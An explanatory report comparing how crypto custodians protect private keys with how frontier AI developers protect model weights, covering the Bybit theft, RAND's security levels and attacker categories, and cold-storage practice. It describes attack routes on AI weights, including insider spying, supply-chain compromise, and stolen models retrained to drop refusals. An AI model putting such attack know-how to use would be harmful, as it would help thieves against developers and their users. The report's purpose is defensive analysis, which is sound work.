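# How the security of major crypto custodians compares with that of frontier AI developers

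## Keys, weights and what "security maturity" means

Crypto custodians are firms that hold, for clients, the secret numbers that control digital money such as bitcoin. Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the most capable of their time and do not release the model weights, the files of numbers that make the models work. Both kinds of firm guard digital files that a thief can copy without removing the original. Both also attract government hackers, and neither can reliably undo a theft.

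Bybit, a large crypto exchange, is a useful test case for comparing how well crypto custodians guard their keys and AI developers guard their weights. In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, the largest theft in crypto's history, even though the exchange had many of the customary safeguards in place. The theft is a warning to AI developers if they protect their weights less well today than Bybit protected its funds, but it is mostly relevant to the crypto industry if they protect them better.

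### Private keys and the firms that hold them

A blockchain is a ledger of payments that many computers copy and check, with no bank in charge. Funds on it sit at an address, which is roughly an account number, and spending them requires the matching private key, a short secret number (32 bytes for Bitcoin). Wallet software picks the private key at random, calculates a public key from it, and derives the address from the public key. Nobody knows a practical way to work out the private key from the address, so an owner can share the address freely.

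When an owner pays someone, their wallet drafts a transaction listing the funds to move and the receiving address, then combines it with the private key to produce a digital signature. Computers on the network use the public key to test whether the matching private key produced this signature for this exact transaction. If even one digit of the amount is changed, the test fails. The computers also check that the transaction follows the network's rules, but not whether the owner wanted the payment.

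Valid transactions go into a block, and every block carries a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the data) of the block before it. Altering an old payment would change that fingerprint and every later one, so the other computers would reject the altered copy. A bank can reverse a fraudulent transfer because it keeps the books, but no single party keeps a blockchain's records. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018) warns that a transfer made with a stolen key is generally final. *Crypto-Asset Safekeeping by Banking Organizations*, from the three main US bank regulators (the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC), notes that settlement on open blockchains can be probabilistic, meaning the chance of a reversal shrinks towards zero over time but never reaches it. A victim of theft has no way to trigger such a reversal.

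A thief therefore needs only a valid signature on the wrong transaction, not the key itself. The people who robbed Bybit got that signature by deceiving the staff authorized to sign.

A crypto wallet holds keys, not money, according to *Crypto Asset Custody Basics for Retail Investors*, by staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission. An owner who loses the key loses the funds for good, so many people have a firm keep it for them. An exchange, which is a marketplace for crypto, is a custodian because it holds customers' deposits while they trade. It keeps some keys online because customers expect to withdraw at any hour. A specialist custodian sells safekeeping itself, mostly to funds and companies, and can take longer to process withdrawals. A wallet-software supplier provides the programs that owners and custodians use to prepare and sign transactions, and it holds no key that could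 move the money by itself.

Regulators decide whether a firm is a custodian by asking who controls the asset. The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC consider a bank to control a crypto-asset when it can reasonably demonstrate that no other party, including the customer, has enough information to move the asset without the bank. Taking over a customer's existing key does not meet that test, because the customer may have kept a copy. A bank will therefore usually have the customer transfer the asset to it on the blockchain. The Central Bank of Bahrain's rulebook (2019) does not treat suppliers of non-custodial wallets as custodians, because they only provide technology while the user keeps control and responsibility. Dfns, in *Custodial or Non-Custodial*, reads the EU's crypto regulation, MiCA, the same way, though Dfns sells wallet technology and has an interest in that reading.

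The line makes sense in law but is awkward for security, because a supplier that cannot move a client's money may still write the software that shows the client what it is signing. The US regulators cover bought-in technology only briefly, advising a bank to weigh the risks of buying software or hardware against those of using it as a service. For a sub-custodian (a second firm that holds the keys for the bank), by contrast, they set out due diligence on key management, record-keeping and insolvency.

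### Model weights and what a thief gains

A current AI model is a very long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) describes them as "sequences of numbers stored in a file or series of files". RAND (2024), a US research organisation, puts the weights of frontier models in the terabytes and expects them to grow. One terabyte is about thirty billion times the size of a Bitcoin key. This matters for defence because a key fits on a scrap of paper, while a thief would have to send a terabyte over a network or carry it out on a device.

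To run a model, an operator has to hold all its weights, decrypted, in the memory of the chips that do the calculation, and one chip has room for only a small part of them. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains the usual solution for models built from many "experts", sub-networks of which only a few work on any given piece of text. The operator spreads the experts over the chips of several machines and sends each query to the chips that hold the right ones. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) gives a sense of the minimum hardware needed. LMSYS engineers rebuilt the serving system of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, on 12 machines with eight chips each.

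A busy service runs many copies of the model at once. According to DeepSeek's figures, which Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces, its two main models occupied up to 278 eight-chip machines (2,224 chips) over 24 hours in late February 2025, and about 227 machines on average. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so it had no secret weights to protect on those machines. A developer running a similar service with closed weights would have to guard every machine.

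OpenAI argues that this need for online availability sets weights apart from other valuable secrets. An operator can permanently disconnect a cold wallet (a key store kept offline) or the master keys behind website certificates from the internet. Weights are useful only while they are reachable, because customers send requests to the machines that hold them and researchers need them on other machines to build the next model. The contrast is fair for cold wallets but weaker for an exchange's hot wallets, whose keys also have to be available around the clock. OpenAI replies in a footnote that secure hardware can protect a key in use but handles only a limited set of operations. This difference is more telling, because signing is a small calculation that fits inside a small locked device, whereas a frontier model is too large to run in one.

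However, weights can be online without being open to copying. RAND points out that most uses of weights do not require anyone to read them in full, so a developer can put them behind interfaces that let staff and customers run the model without being able to copy it.

Someone who steals a model's weights mainly gets the result of training without paying for it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models, compared with less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens (word fragments) once the weights exist. The thief still needs suitable chips and the model's architecture, meaning how the weights fit together, though RAND thinks an attacker might work that out from the weights themselves.

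The thief also escapes the developer's supervision. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND work, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, that monitoring customers' requests doesn't help when the thief runs the model privately, and that further training can remove the refusals the developer trained in. He said that whether stolen weights lose their value as soon as a better model appears depends on the thief. For a country that wants an economic lead, the weights become less valuable over time, though it might still gain years. Someone who wants to use a dangerous model to do something terrible can do so however good the next model is.

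Stolen coins are easier to turn into money than stolen weights, but a custodian that suspects a key has leaked can move the funds to a new address before the thief acts, which makes the old key useless. An AI developer cannot disable a stolen copy of its weights, which works for as long as someone has chips to run it on. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites a model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French developer Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024.

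### What "mature" can mean

Security maturity is the degree to which a firm routinely applies the safeguards its risks require, checks that they work and repairs them when they do not. Custodians and AI developers share no settled definition of the term, and in practice people use it to mean one of three narrower things.

One of the three meanings of "security maturity" is having the right controls in written policy. A firm may have a policy that keys stay offline or that two employees must approve any copy of the weights. This is the easiest of the three to learn about because firms like to publish their policies, but a policy doesn't show whether employees follow it when they are busy.

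Another is assurance, meaning evidence from outside the firm, such as an audit, examination or test, that the controls exist and work. A common form is certification to ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Hacken, a security company that prepares crypto firms for the certificate, describes it as independent evidence that a firm manages its risks "in a disciplined, repeatable way". That is close to the strict meaning of maturity, but it concerns management. An auditor who confirms that a firm assesses its risks every year has not tested whether someone could steal from it. The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC want a bank's crypto audits to be more specific and to cover how the bank generates, stores and deletes keys.

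The third is resistance to a given attacker, which can be judged only once the attacker is specified. Each of RAND's five security levels is the security a system needs against one category of attacker, from amateurs to the best-resourced state operations. A badly run firm can go years without facing a serious attacker, while a well-run one can be breached by a foreign intelligence service. RAND lists US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft among organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches.

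RAND's experts scored how likely a single operation is to succeed, and RAND adds that the total risk rises when many attempts are likely. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ succeeds is $1-(1-p)^n$. At a 5% chance per attempt, twenty attempts give about a 64% chance of at least one success. These numbers are only an illustration, as nobody has measured $p$ for these firms. A clean record may therefore reflect strong defences or few attempts so far.

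Bybit's case shows that the three do not always go together. Bybit (2023) announced an ISO 27001 certificate that took effect on 18 May of that year, and predicted that it would help the exchange keep its "clean record of never suffering a hack or major security incident". Twenty-one months later, attackers stole the $1.5 billion after breaking into Safe, the supplier of Bybit's wallet software. VnExpress's *Bybit CEO* reports that Safe confirmed the investigators' findings and stated that there was no vulnerability within Bybit and that its signers had followed proper procedure. Bybit has since maintained that its wallet security followed industry best practice at the time.

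Bybit has an obvious motive to say so, but Safe's statement carries more weight because Safe was taking the blame. If both are right, Bybit had documented controls and an outside certificate, and its staff followed the procedure, yet the attack still succeeded. The certificate could still have been accurate. ISO 27001 requires a firm to manage risks from its suppliers, but certifying Bybit does not test Safe's security. It is harder to say whether a better procedure would have caught the fraud, and the answer affects how mature we should consider Bybit's security to have been.

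### Thefts that show and thefts that may not

Past thefts are the obvious evidence of how well an organisation resists attack, but the record is uneven between the two industries. Anyone can read a public blockchain, so stolen funds leave a permanent record of the amount, time and destination. *Bybit just suffered the biggest attack in crypto history* (McGrath, 2025) reported that the exchange's chief executive confirmed the loss from an offline wallet on the day it happened. Outsiders see only a transfer, however, and someone still has to recognise it as a theft. An exchange could probably absorb a small theft quietly, but customers will discover a large one when they try to withdraw their funds.

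A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the developer's copy working, so the only traces are in the developer's own logs, if the thief has not tampered with them. The leaks of Meta's and Mistral's models came to light because copies turned up online, which a spy would try to avoid. In a conversation with Nevo, Rodriguez and Harris discuss a useful parallel, the espionage campaign that began in 2019 through the software company SolarWinds. Hackers thought to work for Russian intelligence hid a backdoor in SolarWinds' updates, reached 18,000 organisations and picked more than 200 to exploit, including Microsoft and the Pentagon. They went undetected for about 14 months. Even afterwards, Nevo says, outsiders could not fully establish what they took, partly because private companies tend to play down such losses. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority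 of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

Let $d$ be the chance that a theft, if it happened, would have become public by now. Hearing of no theft multiplies the odds that one happened by $1-d$. If $d$ is 0.95 for a big custodian, the odds fall twentyfold. If $d$ is 0.2 for an AI developer facing a careful state attacker, they fall by only a fifth. These values are guesses, but for any plausible pair, the absence of a known theft is strong evidence that a large custodian has not been robbed and weak evidence that an AI developer has not.

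The firms' own accounts do not fill the gap, because both industries choose what to disclose. The SEC tells investors to ask a custodian how it safeguards keys, who has access to them and whether it hands storage to a subcontractor, which suggests that custodians do not routinely publish the answers. RAND accepts that AI developers hold security information they cannot responsibly share. It partly overcame this by interviewing 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, so its account is better than anything the companies have published about themselves. However, that account dates from 2024 and relies partly on people describing their own companies' defences.

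## RAND's five security levels and where AI developers stand on them

RAND's scale ranks a system by the strongest attacker it can probably withstand, so it suits a crypto exchange as well as an AI developer. Its labels, SL1 to SL5, are now common shorthand for how well AI developers protect their model weights. RAND's 2024 report did not grade the companies, though people sometimes cite it as if it had. The grades in circulation are informed guesses by outsiders, based partly on what the companies publish about themselves.

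### How RAND built the scale

Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) wrote *Securing AI Model Weights* to give AI companies and governments a shared vocabulary for security. By then, several companies had published policies promising stronger security for more dangerous models, but those policies did not yet include concrete plans, and two security teams could have very different ideas of what "strong" meant.

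Interviews were a primary source. Besides the 14 senior staff at AI companies, the 32 people counted in the methods chapter include four independent experts who had worked at such companies, so more than half knew a developer from the inside. The rest were government security specialists, prominent figures from the security industry and two experts on insider threats. (The conclusion counts 31 interviewees, and RAND does not explain the difference.)

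*Securing AI Model Weights* lists 38 attack vectors, or ways for a thief to get closer to the weights, in nine categories. Four are ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, stealing logins, breaking the access-control system, and bypassing it, for instance by finding a forgotten and less secure copy of the weights. One covers attacks specific to AI, such as distillation, which means training an imitation on the model's answers. The other four cover eavesdropping and other difficult routes into isolated systems, physical break-ins, suppliers, and people, whom an attacker may bribe, blackmail or plant as job applicants. The report includes a method if there was a documented case of it working, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts said they knew of cases that were never made public.

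The experts then estimated how likely each kind of attacker was to succeed with each method. Scores run from 1 (a chance of up to 20%) to 5 (more than 80%), in steps of 20 percentage points. Each score is for one operation against an average technology company with only basic defences. Success means getting a useful step closer to the weights, which may still be a long way from stealing them. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, so the published scores are a rough middle of expert opinion. RAND set them by circulating drafts, collecting objections and holding workshops, and disregarded opinions that known cases contradicted.

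The scores are expert judgements. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers, but differed widely about physical access, suppliers, human spying and what the strongest states can do. They agreed that nobody could be confident about attacks specific to AI. The scale is therefore least certain at the top, where the attackers are foreign intelligence services.

### Five kinds of attacker

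RAND sorts attackers into five groups, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. The last two columns below count entries in RAND's table of scores.

| Attacker | Size of one operation | Methods scored above 1, out of 38 | Methods scored 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | 10 | 0 |
| OC2, professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | 15 | 0 |
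| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | 29 | 2 |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber powers | About 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | 37 | 9 |
| OC5, their top-priority operations | About 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | 38 | 20 |

The number of feasible attack methods grows most between OC2 and OC3, where crime syndicates and insiders enter. States add few new methods. RAND's text lists eight that only states can use, which matches the number in its table that first become feasible at OC4. A ninth, military takeover, is feasible only at OC5. The report's summary gives "about a dozen", which doesn't match the table. States' main advantage is that their attacks are more likely to succeed. An OC3 attacker has a better than 80% chance of success with two methods, tricking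 staff and widening access it already has, while an OC5 attacker has that chance with 20.

The budgets can mislead because they cover one operation and leave out what the attacker already owns. RAND warns against estimating a system's security by what it would cost to break in from scratch, because a state develops its tools once and uses them many times. RAND also assumes a foreign attacker working in secret. Defending a company against its own government is much harder if that government is willing to raid it.

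RAND cites an estimate that North Korea, whose hackers rob crypto firms, spends $400 million to $800 million a year on hacking. That would pay for dozens of OC4 operations, but a single full OC5 operation would cost more than a year's budget. The estimate goes back to a defector's account to the BBC in 2015, so it is reliable only to an order of magnitude. Still, it suggests that custodians should treat OC4 attacks as a routine threat. RAND thinks the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5.

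### What each level requires

The security levels are numbered to match the attacker categories, so an SL3 system can likely stop an OC3 operation, an SL4 system can likely stop most OC4 operations, and so on. RAND also gives a benchmark for each level, listing the measures it estimates to be the minimum. Each list includes everything on the lists for lower levels.

RAND places each security measure in the level that matches the weakest attacker who scores above 1 with the method the measure defends against. Buying influence over a company through investments scores 1 for every attacker up to OC3 and 3 for OC4, so the vetting of investors first appears at SL4. A score of 1 allows up to a 20% chance of success, so a method that works 15% of the time counts as infeasible. Other measures at that level may well block the method anyway, and RAND adjusted the lists with its experts instead of applying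 the rule mechanically, but no level guarantees safety against an attacker who keeps trying.

SL1 is ordinary good practice: access controls, logs, two-factor login, software updates, and an internal review at least once a year. RAND considers it sufficient against only the most trivial attackers.

SL2 means following industry best practices everywhere. Weights are stored only on servers, and the company encrypts them and keeps the decryption keys in a separate management system. Anyone accessing the weights confirms their identity with a physical security key, and does so again after more than about a minute of inactivity. The company searches its network for stray copies, pays outsiders to test its defences, and has people on call around the clock. SL2 does not cover insider threats, which RAND calls one of the biggest risks at this level.

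SL3 adds them. It asks a company to assume that the attacker has unexpected access, either as an employee or by having taken over an employee's device. Weights stay in a few central places and staff work with them through interfaces that make copying hard. RAND suggests ceilings on how many people may have each kind of access:

- 100 people may run their own code on the weights where the system caps how much data can come out;
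- 50 may work with them directly on an isolated network;
- 20 may make copies.

People with access to weights or sensitive systems go through extensive screening every six months. An elite outside team attacks the company, using real employee logins to simulate an insider threat. The security team has at least 24 people or 5% of all staff, whichever is larger, and at least one member has first-hand experience of state-level hackers.

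At SL4 the company no longer relies on software and general-purpose hardware at critical points. It uses specialised hardware there instead, including hardware that caps outgoing data and, when the technology is ready, confidential computing. Only approved programs may run on devices with access. Changes to the code that guards the weights must wait at least 24 hours so that several people can object. The security team has about 100 or more people, at least ten of whom have experience with state-level hackers, and it can veto product decisions. A company with over 2,000 employees would already need 100 security staff under the 5% rule for SL3, so for a large developer the step up is more in skill and authority than in numbers. RAND suspects that a cloud provider's standard service cannot meet this level.

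At SL5, the company keeps its weights on a network with no outside connection or inside specialised locked hardware that does not yet exist for AI. Armed guards protect the weights, and nobody accesses the system alone. Executives and people with sensitive knowledge get bodyguards. If someone loses a key, the data are gone for good. The company leaves a broken service down if repairing it would break a security rule.

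RAND also asks for two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer counts only if the team believes it would hold even if every other layer were completely undermined. Testers attack each layer separately, and if any layer fails, RAND considers the whole system to have failed.

The strictness makes sense arithmetically. Suppose an attacker has a chance $q$ of defeating any one layer and the layers fail independently. The chance of defeating all $k$ layers is $q^k$. With $q$ at 0.3, that comes to 9% for two layers, 0.8% for four and less than 0.01% for eight. Now let $c$ be the chance of a common-cause failure, one compromise that defeats every layer at once, such as the theft of an administrator's account that controls them all. The total becomes

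$$c+(1-c)\,q^k$$

With $c$ at 1%, the results are 9.9%, 1.8% and 1.0%. Going from four layers to eight reduces the risk by less than one percentage point, and almost all the remaining risk comes from the shared weakness. The figures are invented, but the pattern holds for any values. Beyond a few layers, looking for what the layers have in common helps more than adding another.

The experts agreed on the lists of measures for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed over details for SL3. For SL4 and SL5 they disagreed about the basic idea, with views ranging from the claim that the SL3 measures would stop every attacker to the claim that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They particularly disputed how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a company cuts the number drastically, for example to the low tens, while others thought such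 a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. RAND argues that copy-resistant interfaces make this choice less difficult. That seems right, but the SL3 ceilings still allow 50 people direct access on an isolated network, which is more than the experts who want drastic cuts would accept.

### What RAND said about AI developers

RAND says its benchmarks are neither a standard nor a compliance regime, and that judging whether a real system meets them is challenging and even controversial. It did not inspect any company's defences, and it makes only a few general statements about the state of the industry, without naming any company.

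Nevo and colleagues list eight urgent priorities that frontier AI developers had "not yet comprehensively implemented". They are a security plan focused on the theft of weights, fewer and better-monitored places where copies are stored, fewer people with access, interfaces that make the weights harder to copy, a programme against insider threats, several layers of defence, realistic test attacks by skilled outsiders, and confidential computing. They thought a company that prioritised these measures could achieve most of them within about a year.

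The list allows a rough grade for the industry. RAND treats centralising the copies as essential at SL2, and most of the other priorities belong to SL3, so an industry that lacked them in 2024 was short of SL3 and perhaps short of SL2 in places. The phrase "not comprehensively" doesn't show how individual developers compared, since it may mean that every company had half of each measure, or that one company had them all and another had none. RAND also notes that organisations well beyond AI had already adopted many of the measures, especially at the lower levels.

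RAND's report says that if AI systems become much more capable within a few years, sufficient security will need investment "well beyond what the default trajectory appears to be". No developer could have reached SL5 in 2024, however much it spent. RAND thought it infeasible to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state with off-the-shelf products and standard industry methods, and it suggested that the missing measures might take about five years to develop and deploy.

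### What the companies claim and what outsiders estimate

Among the documents that outsiders use to grade AI developers, Anthropic has published the most detailed account of its own security. Since May 2025, the company has applied the third of its AI Safety Levels, ASL-3. Despite the similar name, ASL-3 is Anthropic's own standard and is separate from RAND's SL3, so a company that claims to meet it is not claiming to meet every item on RAND's list.

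*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on the protection of AI companies' internal models, compares Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report with RAND's lists of security measures. It finds one SL4 measure fully in place, a rule that only approved programs may run, and another partly in place, a limit on how much data can leave Anthropic's systems. Anthropic enforces that limit in its network, whereas RAND specifies hardware enforcement at SL4. The essay also reads the security section of Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap as showing a gap between the company's current defences and those it wants within roughly a year. All of this is self-reported by Anthropic, though a company has little reason to invent shortcomings.

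A company that has adopted a few SL4 measures is not at SL4, because each level also includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND advises companies in a hurry to start early on measures that take years, while also working on the basics. A mixture of levels may therefore be a sign of good planning, but a thief will still look for the weakest part of the company's security.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which ties safeguards to a model's capabilities, has two thresholds, High and Critical. It requires extra safety and security controls during development for any model that has reached Critical in a tracked category, or that OpenAI expects to reach it, even if the company never releases the model. The essay describes this as unusual, since most companies' policies say little about models used only in-house, but identifies two gaps. OpenAI may never test some internal variants against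 the threshold, and a model between High and Critical can be more dangerous than the public one without triggering the rule. The essay suggests that OpenAI may also be taking some SL4 steps, though the company has published less about them. It criticizes AI companies in general for remaining vague about how they will secure their riskier models, much as RAND did two years earlier.

In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3, that some very advanced ones might have started on SL4, and that some were much lower. She said that the estimate was her own and that none of this was public. She co-leads a group that works on security for these companies and talks to them, so she has better information than most outsiders but also a professional interest in the subject. She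 also said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops, which fits her estimate badly because RAND's list rules this out at SL2. She may have been thinking of the developers at lower levels, or "finishing SL2" may have been generous.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* estimates that the companies' defences in 2026 are "broadly equivalent" to SL3, but gives no method for the estimate. It also argues that a series of lapses at Anthropic in the spring of 2026 shows a low baseline of security. That is hard to reconcile with SL3, which assumes that basic security is in place everywhere. The lapses did not involve stolen weights, so both judgements can be correct, but only if Anthropic protects its weights much better than the rest of its business.

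The estimates rise from somewhere below SL3 in 2024 to about SL3 in 2026, but this is weak evidence of progress. The three sources used different methods or stated none, and none was based on an inspection of a company's systems. Two informed people could easily disagree by half a level. The estimates also don't rank the developers against each other. Thiergart does not say which companies she thinks are behind, and the essay grades all of them together, so neither gives a level for Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or Mistral. Neither rates AI developers as a group as able to withstand the standard operations of leading cyber powers, and large crypto custodians already have to expect attackers of that kind.

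### Why a single number can mislead

RAND assigns security levels to individual systems, and an AI developer runs several. Its report separates five settings in which weights need protecting: training, research on finished models, the company's internal use, the public service, and copies that another organisation runs on its own machines. A developer could protect its public service at SL3 while its researchers work with the same weights under weaker rules. The weights are then only as secure as the weaker setting, because targeting a less secure copy is one of RAND's 38 attack methods and scores 5 for state attackers.

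*Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that the most dangerous models are often ones the public never sees, such as versions without safeguards kept for testing, versions trained to misbehave so that researchers can study the result, and versions with extra hacking skill. A thief who took one of these would not need to remove the refusals. The essay's main proposal is that companies list every internal model, sort them automatically by risk, and protect the riskier ones well enough to stop at least an OC4 attacker. This would be cheaper than raising the whole company to SL4 at once, and the company could try the stricter rules on a smaller group of staff first. But the company would have to know what models it has, and the essay questions whether internal variants always go through the tests that would flag them.

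Another difficulty is that RAND defines the levels by the attacker but wrote the lists of measures in 2024 for the attackers of 2024. Its experts gave amateurs a score of 1, and professional opportunists a 2, for finding and exploiting a zero-day, a software flaw that the maker does not yet know about. In May 2025 Thiergart reported that someone had used OpenAI's o3 model to find one in the core of the Linux operating system. *Closing the AI Security Gap* says that the average time between the discovery of a flaw and a working exploit fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours by 2026, and that the newest models might rival some of the best-resourced hacking groups. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo likewise expects AI to make weaker attackers increasingly capable.

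If that is right, a developer could implement every measure on the 2024 list for SL3 and still fail to stop an OC3 attacker in 2026. RAND expected the lists to need correction and marked seven of the 38 scores as likely to change very rapidly. Custodians face the same problem, since their attackers can use the same tools.

The levels also cover only the copying or imitation of weights. RAND leaves out sabotage and an AI company's other secrets. Thiergart considers the methods behind a model much harder to protect than its weights, because a valuable idea may fit in a few lines of code, which no limit on outgoing data would catch. RAND has extended the original work in *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* and in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which builds a separate scale for such ideas, with 44 attack vectors and five levels.

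The gap is more serious for custodians. The deception of Bybit's signers was closer to sabotage than to theft of a secret, and a custodian could lose its clients' money that way even if no intelligence service could reach its keys. RAND's attacker categories apply easily to crypto, but its lists of measures would need to add ways to ensure that the people who approve an action can see what they are approving.

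### The attempt to reach SL5

Thiergart and Phil Reiner, who runs the Institute for Security and Technology, lead the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry. In May 2025 its stated aim was to give American AI developers the option of SL5 within three years, or by 2028. The group wants the technology and plans to exist in case a company or government decides to use them. Thiergart thought the necessary building work had to happen within one to two years, and that the effort had probably started about three years late.

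She expects that companies can reach the lower levels on their own, but that SL5 will require industry and government to work together. Governments already know how to protect top-secret systems, but some of their methods would be hard for an AI developer to adopt. Many technical staff are not US citizens, security clearances take too long, and strict rules about who may know what would, she says, slow research prohibitively. Few engineers want to move to the desert to work beside an isolated data centre. At the time of her talk, the group had not worked out whether a company could serve customers at SL5.

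*Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a purpose-built SL5 facility for running models that a developer has already trained. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts, uses data diodes (devices that let information pass in only one direction) and relies on mathematically verified protocols where the parts have to communicate. The drawbacks are limited connectivity and fixed software. On paper, this softens RAND's 2024 verdict for one of the five settings. Training and research remain harder to secure because staff need to change things constantly.

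## Keeping the secret offline and limiting what can leave

Custodians keep most of their keys on machines with no network connection. AI developers cannot do that with a model their customers are using, so they try to make its weights slow to copy off their systems.

### Creating and backing up a key

A key that never goes online can still be weak if the device that made it was faulty. A Bitcoin key has 256 bits, which gives far too many combinations to search. If a bad random-number generator makes only 40 of those bits unpredictable, about a trillion candidates remain. A thief can calculate each candidate's address and look it up on the public ledger without access to the device.

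In July 2026 a fault of this kind hit owners of COLDCARD devices, small offline wallets made by Coinkite. Bitcoin Optech (2026) reported that thieves drained wallets on 29 July, and that a firmware bug in one model, the Mk3, had caused it to generate keys with too little randomness. Early estimates put the losses above 1,000 bitcoin. Coinkite's advisory covered firmware going back to March 2021, so some owners had kept guessable keys offline for up to five years.

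Custodians create their most important keys in a key ceremony, a scripted event with witnesses. Typically, staff meet in a closed room with equipment that has never been online. A device generates the key and shows the matching addresses, and staff make backups, test that they restore the key, and seal them. Fidelity Digital Assets, the crypto arm of the fund manager Fidelity, says preparations can begin months ahead and that internal and outside auditors watch to confirm that everyone follows the rules. Padala, who writes about building custody systems, considers the ceremony the most dangerous moment in a key's life because the key material is briefly in one place. Witnesses can catch an employee who departs from the script, but they would probably have missed the COLDCARD bug. Guarding against such a bug requires a review of the generator's code or a second source of randomness mixed into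 the first.

A single backup in a single vault would give a thief one place to rob, and a fire there could destroy the funds for good. Custodians therefore split backups. A common method, secret sharing, hides the key $s$ in a random curve such as

$$f(x)=s+a_1x+a_2x^2$$

and stores one point of the curve in each vault. Any three points determine the curve and therefore $s$, while two points fit every possible key equally well. (The real calculation uses arithmetic modulo a large prime number.) With five vaults, a thief has to rob three, and the custodian can lose two and still recover the key.

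Custodians also retire old keys. *This is How Coinbase Just Moved USD 5 billion in Crypto* quotes the US exchange Coinbase on its 2018 move to a new generation of cold storage. Staff restored the old addresses one at a time and emptied each before starting the next, which took four working days. They gave the public little notice so that attackers could not plan around the move. According to Crowdfund Insider's *Coinbase Executes Onchain Fund Migration, Including Large Bitcoin and Ethereum Transfers*, the exchange made a similar move in November 2025 and described periodic migration as accepted good practice because it limits how long any one key is exposed.

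### How a withdrawal reaches an offline key

A custodian has to decide how much money each key controls. Fidelity Digital Assets describes firms that move assets to maintain a set ratio of hot to cold storage, or to cap the amount behind any one key. BitGo, a US custodian, suggests that its business clients keep three wallets per coin. A cold wallet with strict rules holds most of the money, a standby hot wallet has moderate rules, and another hot wallet with the smallest balance handles daily deposits and withdrawals. The standby wallet works roughly like a warm wallet, though BitGo calls it hot.

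In a firm with all three tiers, a withdrawal usually works like this:

1. The customer requests it, and the custodian checks the customer's identity, the receiving address and the amount.
2. If the amount is small, the hot wallet signs automatically.
3. If it is larger, it waits in the warm wallet until an employee approves it.
4. When these wallets run low, staff draft a refill from the cold wallet on an online computer, which can see the current state of the blockchain. They take the draft to the offline signing device as a QR code, on a memory card or through a restricted link.
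5. Authorised staff check the draft on the device, and the device signs it. They carry the signature back to the online computer, which sends the transaction to the network.

Deposits are simpler because receiving money requires only an address, so a cold wallet can take in funds without anyone touching its key.

In a cold withdrawal the key stays offline, but data must pass to the offline device and back. The accounting firm KPMG points out that a custodian's offline key systems must communicate with online ones throughout the day, and that any person or program able to authorise the use of a key becomes a target. If someone tampers with the draft transaction on the online computer, the offline device may sign the wrong one. Bybit's signers approved transfers from its cold wallet through a web application that Safe supplied, and the thieves attacked that application.

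The software on the connected side therefore matters as much as the offline device, and there can be a lot of it. When BitGo changed the file format for cold withdrawals of bitcoin and similar coins, it told clients to update both its offline signing tool and the software that links their own systems to BitGo's (*PSBT for Cold Wallets*, 2025).

### What custodians mean by "cold"

Coinbase has published the clearest figure. Coinbase's page for its Vault product, as it stood in April 2024, stated that 98% of bitcoin was "totally offline", in safe deposit boxes and physical vaults in different places. The figure covers bitcoin only, and a small hot share can still be a lot of money. For a custodian holding $10 billion, 2% is $200 million. If a thief gets the hot wallet's key, the loss is at most

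$$B+RT$$

where $B$ is the wallet's balance, $R$ is the rate at which the firm refills it and $T$ is the time until someone notices. A custodian that refills automatically can lose more than its published hot share.

Coinbase's more recent descriptions suggest a different kind of cold storage from a piece of paper in a bank vault. Tusar, who co-heads the firm's institutional business, says in *The Standard in Crypto Custody* that Coinbase splits keys into shares, stores these in separate places and never assembles them, even to sign. He calls its cold storage air-gapped and "fully offline", but also says that Coinbase processes transactions around the clock and uses cross-domain systems, a military technology for passing checked data between networks of different sensitivity. These claims are compatible if "offline" means that the machines holding the shares have no internet connection and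 exchange only small, inspected messages with the outside.

This kind of cold storage is also faster. Blaushild's 2019 talk for Coinbase's custody business, *Smart contract interaction out of the coldest of storage*, presented friction as a drawback of cold storage that long-term holders nonetheless welcomed. In AlphaStreet's transcript of Coinbase's earnings call for the last quarter of 2025, an executive credits the new multi-party cold storage with speeding up customers' transactions. Faster transactions are more convenient for clients, but a slow process gives staff time to notice a mistake, so a custodian that removes the friction should add deliberate delays for large sums.

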